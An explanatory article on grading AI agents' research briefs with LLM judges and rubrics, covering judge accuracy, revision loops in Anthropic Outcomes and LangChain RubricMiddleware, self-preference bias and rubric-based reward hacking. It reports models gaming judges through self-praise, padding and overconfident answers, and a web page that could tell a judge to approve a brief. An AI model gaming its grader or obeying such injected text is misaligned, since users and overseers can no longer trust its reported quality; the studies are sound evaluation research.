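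The study still suggests a better way to divide the work. A program can read from the log whether the agent changed the database. A judge can decide the harder question of whether the policy allowed the change, but only if it has the policy and the customer's records. Im also tested model-based checks meant to prevent forbidden changes. The checks received a summary that left out details such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so in the cases Im traced, they rejected valid requests. They also did not significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes.

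Judges that see only the conversation may have trouble recognizing failures more generally. Im cites another study of the same benchmark, in which judges tried to tell failed conversations from successful ones across 9,876 trajectories. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What makes a judge more reliable

Because these studies differ in many ways, we can't tell from them how much any single factor matters. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on the same criteria against the same human labels. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for the trajectories of coding agents. Hired annotators and a separate internal group each labelled every criterion. The two groups agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled the disagreements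 by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in each category of criterion and then averaged the categories:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
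| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On research reports, the best judge matches the human graders. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, is less than seven points behind the best judge on these reports, but almost 18 points behind on coding trajectories. The reports average about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) and the trajectories about 49,000, so the judge has far more material to search for evidence. It also has to follow the failed attempts and repairs in a trajectory in order. A team can perhaps use a cheaper judge for one-page briefs, but it should be more careful if a criterion depends on the agent's whole search history.

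No single model was the best judge of everything. GPT-5.4 came first on coding and fifth on research reports.

RuVerBench took some of its research criteria from *ResearchRubrics*, the study by Sharma and colleagues, yet its judges did much better. The studies used different measures, balanced accuracy and macro-F1, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Peng and colleagues used newer models and settled their labels more carefully. They also removed about 6% of the original criteria because people couldn't label them reliably. Some depended on taste, some needed unavailable information, and some combined several conditions. A team that keeps such criteria in its rubric should expect its judge to do worse than the table suggests.

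The wording of the judge's instructions affected weak models more than strong ones. A team using a weak model as its judge therefore has more to gain from testing several wordings, and more reason to recheck the judge after changing even a few words.

Peng and colleagues also compared judging one criterion at a time with judging several in a batch. Batching saved time and money but lowered accuracy, which supports Rao and Callison-Burch's choice to send a separate request for each criterion. The team can measure how much batching lowers accuracy by running both methods on the first 50 briefs.

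Taking a majority vote over several verdicts improved reliability, but each additional vote helped less. Voting would have changed very few of the verdicts in Im's study, including the judge's approvals of forbidden changes, because its verdicts were so consistent across repeated runs.

Even the best balanced accuracy in the table doesn't show how many bad briefs a judge would pass. Suppose a judge has a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on each of the six criteria and its errors are independent. If it is equally good at recognising met and unmet criteria, it passes a brief with one fault only about 4% of the time, because it has to miss the fault and make no mistake on the other five criteria. However, it also rejects 28% of good briefs. A more lenient judge with the same balanced accuracy might recognise 99% of met criteria and 90.4% of unmet ones. It would reject only 6% of good briefs but pass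 9% of those with one fault. If the false-pass rate had to stay below 5%, the team could use only the first judge.

### Which criteria to give the judge

When grading research reports, the judges in RuVerBench were most reliable on format and least reliable on logic and facts. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. When grading coding trajectories, the judges were least reliable on whether agents used tools properly and followed rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% when judging whether an agent had planned and tracked its progress, but 72.1% when judging whether it had used its tools properly.

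In one example from the benchmark, an agent had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention that it had been told this. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but explained that a rule in its workspace forbade it. The criterion required the agent to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge wrongly passed the agent for not revealing the key, which was a more obvious requirement than the one in the criterion. Im's judge may have made a similar mistake when it passed a polite conversation that ended in a forbidden cancellation.

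These results suggest dividing the rubric for the briefs as follows:

| Criterion | Evidence needed | Who or what should check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The assignment and the brief | Judge |
| Sources open | A live request to each address | Code, with the judge checking that the page is readable |
| Quotations match | The text of each cited page | Code |
| Quotations support | The claim, the passage and the text around it | Judge with access to the page |
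| Company figures | The company's report to the regulator | Code to fetch the report, then the judge to compare the figures |
| Synthesis | The brief and its sources | Judge if people agree on the criterion, otherwise a person |

An LLM judge is well suited to scoring "coverage" because it is given all the evidence, and the rubric already specifies what a section must contain. The program that checks whether quotations match only needs to ignore harmless differences, such as the style of quotation marks or a line break.

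"Quotations support" needs more care. A judge that reads only the brief sees a claim followed by a plausible quotation, much as Im's judge saw a courteous conversation. It should also receive the quoted passage and the paragraphs around it, because a sentence just before the quotation may limit the finding to one city. The code that checks the quotation can save this text and pass it to the judge, which then doesn't have to find the page again. The team can also check later what evidence the judge had.

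A reference helps with company figures in the same way as it did in the study by Zhao and colleagues. If the judge has the official report, it only has to compare two numbers and check that they cover the same period. Without the report, it has to guess from the citation whether the figure is right. Code can usually find the report, but it may miss it when the brief is about a subsidiary whose results appear under another company's name. Such cases should go back to the agent as missing evidence.

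The published results are least informative about the "synthesis" criterion. RuVerBench left out criteria that depend on taste, so its high scores don't apply to a criterion on which two careful readers disagree. The team could narrow the criterion, for instance by requiring the conclusion to combine findings from at least two sources and make a point found in no single source. People and the judge could then look for the same thing, although some briefs that met the narrower criterion would still read like a list to a good editor.

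## How an agent grades and revises its own work

Once a judge has passed its held-out test, the agent can use the judge's verdicts to decide when a brief is finished. Having the agent reread its own draft without a judge would be simpler. Researchers have tried this for several years, and the results depend heavily on how easy the work is to check.

### Rereading without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models could not improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models could not find errors in reasoning but could fix an error once someone told them where it was.

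*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with newer models and more open-ended work. The researchers gave 34 models 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. When the models had five turns to improve their answers unaided, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models which items they had failed, most of the large ones scored above 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from about 19% to 98.4%. The hints and the final score came from the same checklist, so a reader might rate the answers lower. But the models could clearly act on specific criticism, though they rarely came up with it themselves.

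Later work found tasks where rereading does help. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers unaided. One task was to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula was true, a problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94%. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model turned wrong answers into right ones 12.75% of the time and right answers into wrong ones 13.25% of the time, so its accuracy fell slightly.

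Stav and colleagues' results suggest that an agent rereading its brief could notice a missing section more easily than a quotation that doesn't fully support the brief's claim, though they did not test long-form writing. A stronger model won't necessarily do better. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than a stronger one did, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to fix.

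### The loop in Anthropic's Outcomes

Outcomes, which Anthropic released as a public beta in May 2026, gives the agent specific complaints without involving a person. It works like this:

1. The user sends a description of the brief for the agent and a rubric for the judge. The user can also limit the number of attempts. The default is 3 and the maximum is 20.
2. The agent starts work at once and saves the brief as a file.
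3. The system starts a judge, which Anthropic calls the grader, in a separate context window (the text that a model can see at one time). The user can see that the judge is running but cannot see its reasoning.
4. The judge returns a result and explains which criteria the brief met or failed.
5. If the brief failed and attempts remain, the agent receives the explanation and revises. A new judge with no memory of the earlier round then checks the whole brief again.

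Each evaluation has one of five results:

| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The judge found that the brief meets the rubric | The agent stops |
| Needs revision | The judge found a fault, and attempts remain | The agent revises the brief |
| Maximum iterations reached | The judge still wants changes, but no attempts remain | The agent takes one last turn, which nobody grades |
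| Failed | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the description | The agent stops |
| Interrupted | The user stopped the work | The user can set a new task |

Only "satisfied" counts as a pass. A brief that runs out of attempts stays in the output folder and looks as finished as one that passed, so the team's software has to check the result before it sends anything to a client. Nowicki and Bhat add that if the judge keeps finding the same kind of fault until the attempts run out, the agent probably can't act on the feedback, and the extra rounds waste money.

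Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) claims that agents using Outcomes succeeded more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop. The difference was at most 10 points, and harder tasks benefited most. It also reports gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. All these figures come from the company's internal tests. The announcement gives neither the number of tasks nor the method for deciding which attempts succeeded, so it's hard to tell whether human graders would have found the same improvement.

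Anthropic's documentation for Outcomes explains how to write a rubric, start the loop and collect the finished files. It doesn't include a step for checking the judge against human graders, though Anthropic recommends such checks in its general advice on evaluation. To calibrate the judge, a team can save each first draft before the agent revises it, along with the judge's first verdict, so that people can grade the same text the judge did.

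### A judge that opens the sources

In Nowicki and Bhat's example, the judge uses its web tools to open every web address cited in the brief on charging stations. It searches each page for the quoted words and decides whether those words support the claim.

The judge rejected the first draft because it discussed demand charges, the fees a utility bases on a station's peak power use, without giving a figure. The draft also took the net loss of EVgo, a charging company, from a news site. The agent added a charge of $20 per kilowatt and found a document on the regulator's website. The judge opened that document and rejected it because it was a press release that EVgo had filed with the regulator. On the third attempt, the agent cited the annual report, and the judge passed the brief. The process took 13 minutes.

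A judge without tools might have accepted the second draft, since the source had the right address and the right figure. But tools help only if the judge uses them, and Nowicki and Bhat warn that judges approve everything by default. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, the judge can find a paragraph on the subject and pass it without opening a source. They advise requiring evidence for each pass, such as a figure or a fetched page, but letting the judge choose how to get it. If the rubric requires a particular command and that command is unavailable, the check may never run.

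Even this careful judge seems to have made a mistake. The final brief supports EVgo's net loss with a quotation that contains only the income statement's heading, dates and units, not the loss itself. The rubric required each quoted passage to back its claim, so a strict human grader would probably have failed the citation, although a reader could presumably find the number on the linked page. None of the six quotations contains the $20 figure either. The rubric required the judge to check each quotation against its claim, but not to check that every claim had a quotation. Human grades on a sample of briefs could have revealed both problems.

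### LangChain's RubricMiddleware

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers a similar loop called RubricMiddleware, also in beta. It starts the judge whenever the agent would otherwise finish. According to LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, the developer chooses the judge model separately, often a smaller and cheaper one than the agent's, and can give the judge tools. The default limit is again three rounds.

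*Introducing Rubrics* (Seshadri and Runkle, 2026) gives an example of how a tool for running tests can help a judge. An agent had to write a function that finds duplicates in a list. Its first version looked correct but crashed when the list contained other lists. The judge ran the tests and reported the failure, and the agent fixed the function on its second attempt. In this example, the test results mostly determine the judge's verdict, and the language model mainly turns them into useful feedback.

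Without tools, LangChain's judge relies on the transcript of the agent's work. From the transcript, the judge can detect problems that the finished brief may hide, such as a cited page that the agent never opened. But the transcript also includes the agent's own account of its work and text from the web pages it read, and a page could contain a sentence telling the judge to approve the brief. LangChain's built-in instructions therefore tell the judge to treat the transcript as untrusted evidence and never as instructions, though a judge may not always comply. Developers can also filter the transcript before the judge sees it.

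LangChain adds another result, "grader error", for when the judge itself breaks down, such as when the model provider doesn't respond in time. According to LangChain's *RubricMiddleware* reference page for developers, the software returns the agent's last answer unchanged if the loop ends without a pass. A program that reads only the answer would then deliver a brief that was rejected or never graded.

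### What a separate context removes

An agent that grades its brief in the same conversation in which it wrote it can still see its reasons for each choice. If it decided earlier that a press release was a good enough source, that reasoning can influence how it grades the citation. It may also rely on its memory of a quotation instead of opening the page again. A judge with a fresh context doesn't see the agent's earlier reasoning, so that reasoning can't influence its grades.

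However, the judge in Outcomes is the same model as the agent, so it has the same knowledge and may misread sources in the same way. If the agent took a finding about one city to apply to the whole country, the judge may do so too. Suppose the agent misreads a source in 10% of briefs. If the judge made mistakes equally often but independently, it would miss the agent's error in about 1% of all briefs. If it repeated half of the agent's mistakes, it would miss the error in 5%.

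A rubric and tools reduce this risk by bringing in information from outside the model. A person wrote the rule that only an annual or quarterly report is acceptable, and the text of the cited page came from the web. The model still has to judge whether a passage supports a claim and whether the last paragraph is a synthesis.

### Measuring self-preference

Judges may also be too generous to their own work, a tendency called self-preference. This is hard to measure because a model may pass its own work more often because the work is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore used criteria that a program can check. Twelve models from five families did the tasks and then judged their own and one another's work. Some tasks came from IFEval, a set of prompts with simple instructions such as "no commas". Others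 came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where each of 5,685 tests served as a criterion.

The researchers looked only at criteria that the work had failed, and calculated:

self-preference ratio = (false-pass rate on the judge's own work) / (average false-pass rate on unrelated models' work)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the work is its own. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone still gets a ratio of 1. The table gives the results on LiveCodeBench for the largest judge in each family. The last column is the ratio when all five judges vote on that model's work.

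| Judge | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio | Ratio for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Six of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1.5. On IFEval, eleven had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Some of these ratios are based on few failures. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for example, comes from 7 wrong passes on 32 failed instructions.

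GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is partly due to the difficulty of the task, since GPT-5 solves most of the problems and the programs it gets wrong tend to have subtle faults. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared programs that judges found about equally hard to assess. The ratio fell to about 14 in the two harder groups and 7 in an easier one, and in the easiest group GPT-5 passed none of its own incorrect programs. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's.

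The ratio can't show whether a judge favours its own style or shares the writer's misunderstanding. If GPT-5 misreads a problem while writing a program, it may misread it again while judging the program. There is some evidence that style or familiarity matters. When the researchers asked nine of the judges to guess which programs were their own, the ratio was 1.88 for the programs they recognised and 0.72 for the rest. The cause makes little difference to a team deciding whether to accept a brief, because the reader gets a faulty brief either way.

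The judges in this study received the finished work and the criterion, but not the reasoning behind the work. The table therefore shows the self-preference that remains when the judge's context is separate from the one that produced the work.

### Subjective criteria

Pombal and colleagues also tested the judges on HealthBench, whose 48,562 criteria include matters of opinion such as tone. No program can check these, so they used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. They measured how far each judge's score for a model differed from the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models to correct for its general strictness or leniency. After this correction, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6. The two Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with those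 of other models.

These shifts measure disagreement with other models, and people might disagree with all of those models. The shifts may also understate the bias, because the reference vote includes a model from each family. Excluding the judge's own family from the vote raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67.

To find which criteria make self-preference worse, they used a regression to predict when a judge would grade an answer too generously. The table shows how much each property of a criterion multiplies the odds of a generous error when the answer is the judge's own, beyond its effect on other models' answers.

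| Property of the criterion | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative wording (describes a fault) | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The interval for communication is so wide that the true effect could be small or very large. Negative wording has a clearer but slight effect, and it is easy to avoid by writing "every quotation supports its claim" instead of "the brief contains a misleading quotation". The length of a criterion made no clear difference. In the rubric for the briefs, "synthesis" is probably the riskiest criterion because it leaves the most room for opinion.

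### Choosing a different judge

One remedy is to have another model judge the briefs. Outcomes always uses the agent's own model as the judge, but RubricMiddleware lets the team choose. One of LangChain's examples pairs a Claude Sonnet agent with a Claude Haiku judge, but those models may be too similar. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 70% more likely to mark a failed test as passed in Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs than in those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to make this mistake when the program came from GPT-oss-120B, the other OpenAI model in the study.

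A judge from another model family may show less self-preference and still grade worse. Llama 4 Maverick passed 58% of unrelated models' failed tests, while GPT-5 passed 38% of its own. The team should therefore choose the judge with the lowest false-pass rate on the agent's briefs, even if it shows some self-preference, provided it doesn't reject too many good briefs.

A panel of judges from different families reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the first table, a majority vote of the five judges lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4. The reduction on LiveCodeBench was significant for four of the five models, but none of the individual changes on IFEval were significant. Judges from different companies still make some of the same mistakes, and on tests that every model had failed, their wrong passes coincided more often than chance would explain. A panel of five also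 needs 30 calls to judge six criteria separately, compared with 6 for one judge.

Other changes to the judge have mixed effects. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' choices between two answers with the combined choice of three other models. Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own answers by 18.7 percentage points, but by only 7.2 after another model had rewritten both answers in the same style. Such rewriting wouldn't work for checking quotations, since it could alter them, but it might help with "synthesis". Larger models generally showed less self-preference there, though GPT-5's results on LiveCodeBench suggest that strong judges aren't always fair. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet's reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

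They also found slightly more self-preference when judges assessed one criterion at a time instead of all together. Separate calls improved accuracy in Peng and colleagues' study, so a team shouldn't give them up only because of the added self-preference. It can try both methods on the first 50 briefs and compare the false passes.

### Whose briefs to use for calibration

Even if a team already has human grades for briefs that other models wrote, calibrating its judge on those briefs could hide how often the judge passes its own failures. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of all criteria, the best result of the twelve judges. It passed only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed, but 38% of those that its own programs failed.

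This is another reason to calibrate the judge on the agent's own briefs. If human graders fail 40 of those briefs and the judge passes 2 of the 40, the false-pass rate of 5% includes any self-preference, and the team doesn't need to measure the ratio separately. Any bad briefs the team adds should also be the agent's own, because briefs from another model may make the judge look stricter than it will be in use. A team that moves its agent to a new model has to repeat the test, even if the judge and the rubric stay the same.

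## What happens when the agent optimises against the rubric

The false-pass rate in the held-out test comes from first drafts, which the agent wrote before it knew what the judge would object to. In use, the agent revises each rejected brief until the judge passes it, and a team may also train the agent on the judge's scores. Both processes favour work that the judge passes, whether or not it is good, so the judge may make more mistakes on the resulting briefs than it did in the test.

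### Several chances to pass

Suppose an agent keeps revising a brief that never becomes good, and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it at each check. If the errors are independent, the probability that the brief passes within n checks is 1 − 0.9^n. That is 27% for 3 checks, the default limit in both Outcomes and RubricMiddleware, and 88% for 20, the maximum in Outcomes.

A judge that overlooks a misleading quotation once will probably overlook it again. The table shows how much this matters if the brief keeps the same fault.

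| Why the judge passes bad briefs | Within 1 check | Within 3 checks | Within 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 10% | 27% | 88% |
| Half random errors, half faults it never catches | 10% | 19% | 68% |
| Faults it never catches | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last row understates the risk because the agent changes the brief between checks. If a revision removes a fault the judge recognises and introduces one it never catches, the brief passes and the agent stops. If every revision replaced the old fault with a new one from the same mix, even a perfectly consistent judge would pass 27% of these briefs within 3 checks. Running the judge several times on an unchanged brief can't reveal this risk.

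Usually the agent repairs some of its work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 briefs are bad at first, and the judge passes every good brief and 10% of the bad ones. Before each new check, the agent repairs half of the rejected briefs.

| Check | Briefs checked | Briefs passed | Bad briefs among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 820 | 20 (2%) |
| Second | 180 | 99 | 9 (9%) |
| Third | 81 | about 45 | about 4 (9%) |

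The first check alone would let through 20 bad briefs, but with later checks, readers receive 33. A brief that passes a later check is almost four times as likely to be bad as one that passes the first, because a larger share of the briefs that reach later checks are bad.

The limit on the false-pass rate must therefore apply to the whole loop. Suppose the team can tolerate a 20% false-pass rate over the loop and the agent can't repair its bad briefs. If the judge's errors are independent, its false-pass rate per check can be at most about 7% for 3 checks and about 1% for 20.

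### A score made of quality, bias and noise

Training a model on the judge's scores applies much more pressure than a few retries. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score combines true quality, which is what people care about, with bias and noise. Bias is what the judge consistently adds or subtracts for features that shouldn't count, such as a confident tone. Noise is random error. An agent can exploit noise by retrying, because another check may give a different verdict on equally bad work. In training, noise largely averages out over thousands of scores, but bias remains.

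The model can raise its score through the bias term alone. Researchers call it reward hacking when the bias term grows while true quality stays level or falls. The judge's score is then a proxy that no longer tracks quality.

Calibration can easily miss a bias that few examples in the calibration set trigger. Suppose the judge passes any brief that ends with an assurance that its sources are reliable. If only 2 of the 200 briefs in the calibration set contain one, the bias can change the measured agreement by at most one percentage point. If training then teaches the agent to add the assurance to every brief, the judge passes them all, and its false-pass rate is 100% even though neither the judge nor the rubric has changed.

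### Biases that researchers added

Wang and colleagues built biases into a judge to see when a model began to exploit them. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, either to follow instructions or to answer health questions. A larger Qwen model scored each answer against a rubric. A second copy of that judge added 0.5 to the score if the answer contained a chosen feature. The score without this bonus was their reference for true quality.

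The researchers dated the start of reward hacking to the training step, or update of the model, at which two things had happened. The gap between the two scores had passed a threshold, and so had the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Start, instruction following | Start, health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
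| Friendly closing phrases | no hacking | step 68 |
| A fixed format | step 301 | no hacking |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |

The model tended to exploit a feature sooner if good answers early in training often contained it. This complicates calibration because a judge's bias toward a feature common in good work may increase its agreement with people on ordinary outputs.

Hacking also made the models worse at their tasks. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, but the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

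The reference is the same judge without the bonus, so any bias the judge already had counts as true quality. The experiment shows how a model finds a known bias, but it can't show how often ordinary judges have biases this large.

### A judge that misreads criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the errors judges make without any added bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak and cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

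Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical / science | 83% / 76% | 92% / 92% |
| Macro-F1 against human experts, medical / science | 76 / 75 | 80 / 80 |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
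| New credits that the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the panel's score for the medical model peaked at step 250, while the training judge's score kept rising until the run ended at step 475. The model's score on HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians, also peaked, reaching 0.293 at step 200 and falling to 0.277 by step 450, a loss of a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and then held roughly steady. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

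The two judges differed by only four to six points in macro-F1 against human experts, yet training against the weaker one produced about seven times as many wrong credits. A small difference in agreement with experts on ordinary work can therefore lead to a large difference in wrong credits under optimisation. The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so the study doesn't show how well the panel would match people on answers from the trained models. If the panel shares some of the training judge's errors, the true rate of wrong credits is higher than the panel's estimate.

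The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general topic match instead of the precise claim. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training.

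The rubric for the briefs can lead to the same errors. For example, the first draft of the "quotations support" criterion allowed any quotation on the right subject to pass. The "coverage" criterion combines two requirements, a section for every topic and a specific fact in each section, so the team could split it in two.

### A rubric that leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse work if the rubric omits something people care about. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without them.

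On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers were 2.8 times as long as before. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational, as they didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

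The size of the reversal also depends on what the judges looked for when they had no rubric. Their instructions were to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. That standard suits medical advice, but it penalises what the rubrics had encouraged. People might have found the two sets of answers closer in quality.

The rubric for the briefs does more to check accuracy, since four of its six criteria concern sources. But it doesn't require every claim to have a quotation, the same gap that let an unsupported figure through in Nowicki and Bhat's example. If the judge rejects a quotation because it doesn't support a claim, the agent can delete the quotation and keep the claim. Readers would then have less reason to trust the brief, but the judge would be right to pass it under the rubric, so a stronger judge wouldn't help. The team would have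 to require a source for every factual claim, and it would learn this only from the graders' overall verdicts.

### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

A stronger judge is the most direct fix for misread criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, it also reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on the science questions. The trained models still lost most comparisons with the original model when the panel used no rubric.

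Strong judges are expensive to use in training because they have to grade every attempt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and ran a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, only every 20 steps. On the medical task, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. A team that compares the two scores during training can stop near the peak.

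Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as training improves the model. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while the training judge's score showed no sign of the peak.

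### Changing the criteria during training

Yang and colleagues address this by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. They score all answers to the same question on the same criteria, which keeps the scores comparable, and they use the full rubric for evaluation.

The table shows the stronger judge's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model between steps 400 and 600.

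| Criteria removed at each step | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline in score but doesn't stop it. On the science task, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with none removed. Peak scores were about the same either way, so a team that stopped at the right moment would gain little from dropout. On the medical task, removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than removing none, and for the smallest model, removing 50% gave no improvement. The researchers ran each condition only once.

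Random removal works less well when a rubric has near-duplicates. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's scores further on both tasks.

### Attacking the rubric before using it

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that repairs the rubric before training begins. One model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

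In tests on pairs of answers where the better one was already known, rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer.

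Training with RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models, with GPT-4.1 as the final judge. The advantage remained after corrections for length and style, and the researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The margins over the best earlier method were often small. On one benchmark, RubricArmor scored 65.2 and the earlier method 64.4.

A team can use the same procedure on its first 50 briefs, with people confirming the defects. A model writes a brief that meets all six criteria but shouldn't go to a reader, and a grader explains what is wrong with it. This would probably reveal the missing requirement for sources before the agent exploits it.

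### Tasks with no honest answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tests whether a rubric pushes a model to claim more than its evidence supports. The benchmark has 169 tasks in which the supplied documents can't support the answer the question demands. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the documents contain no such figure. Under a rubric written by Claude Sonnet, the answer "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, even though it treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An honest explanation that no figure was available scored 36.

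Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible on it. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one and another run of Opus 5 found that the answer broke the task's rules on permitted claims. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks that the researchers selected because earlier rubrics failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%, but rubrics based directly on the rules were never exploited.

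Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence helped only somewhat. On the selected tasks, the rate fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, though the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

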